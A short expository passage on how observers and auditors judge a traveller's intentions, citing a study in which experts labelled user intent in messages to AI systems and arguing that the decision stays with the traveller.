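Observers need clear instructions about what they are judging. For *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), three experts independently labelled the intent behind 1,315 messages from users of AI systems. The researchers used these labels to test software that identified a user's intent from a message, and software that predicted it before the message arrived. They point out that a wrong prediction can still be reasonable, because users often have several sensible next steps. An observer's wrong guess about what a traveller will want can be reasonable for the same reason.

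Observers can share the traveller's mistakes too. People from the same culture tend to have the same theories about what matters in a flight, so their agreement is weak evidence unless they have studied what this traveller does. If well-informed observers still disagree with the traveller, the decision remains the traveller's, but the auditor has a good question to ask next, such as "You've paid extra to avoid the last six early flights. Do you want this one?"
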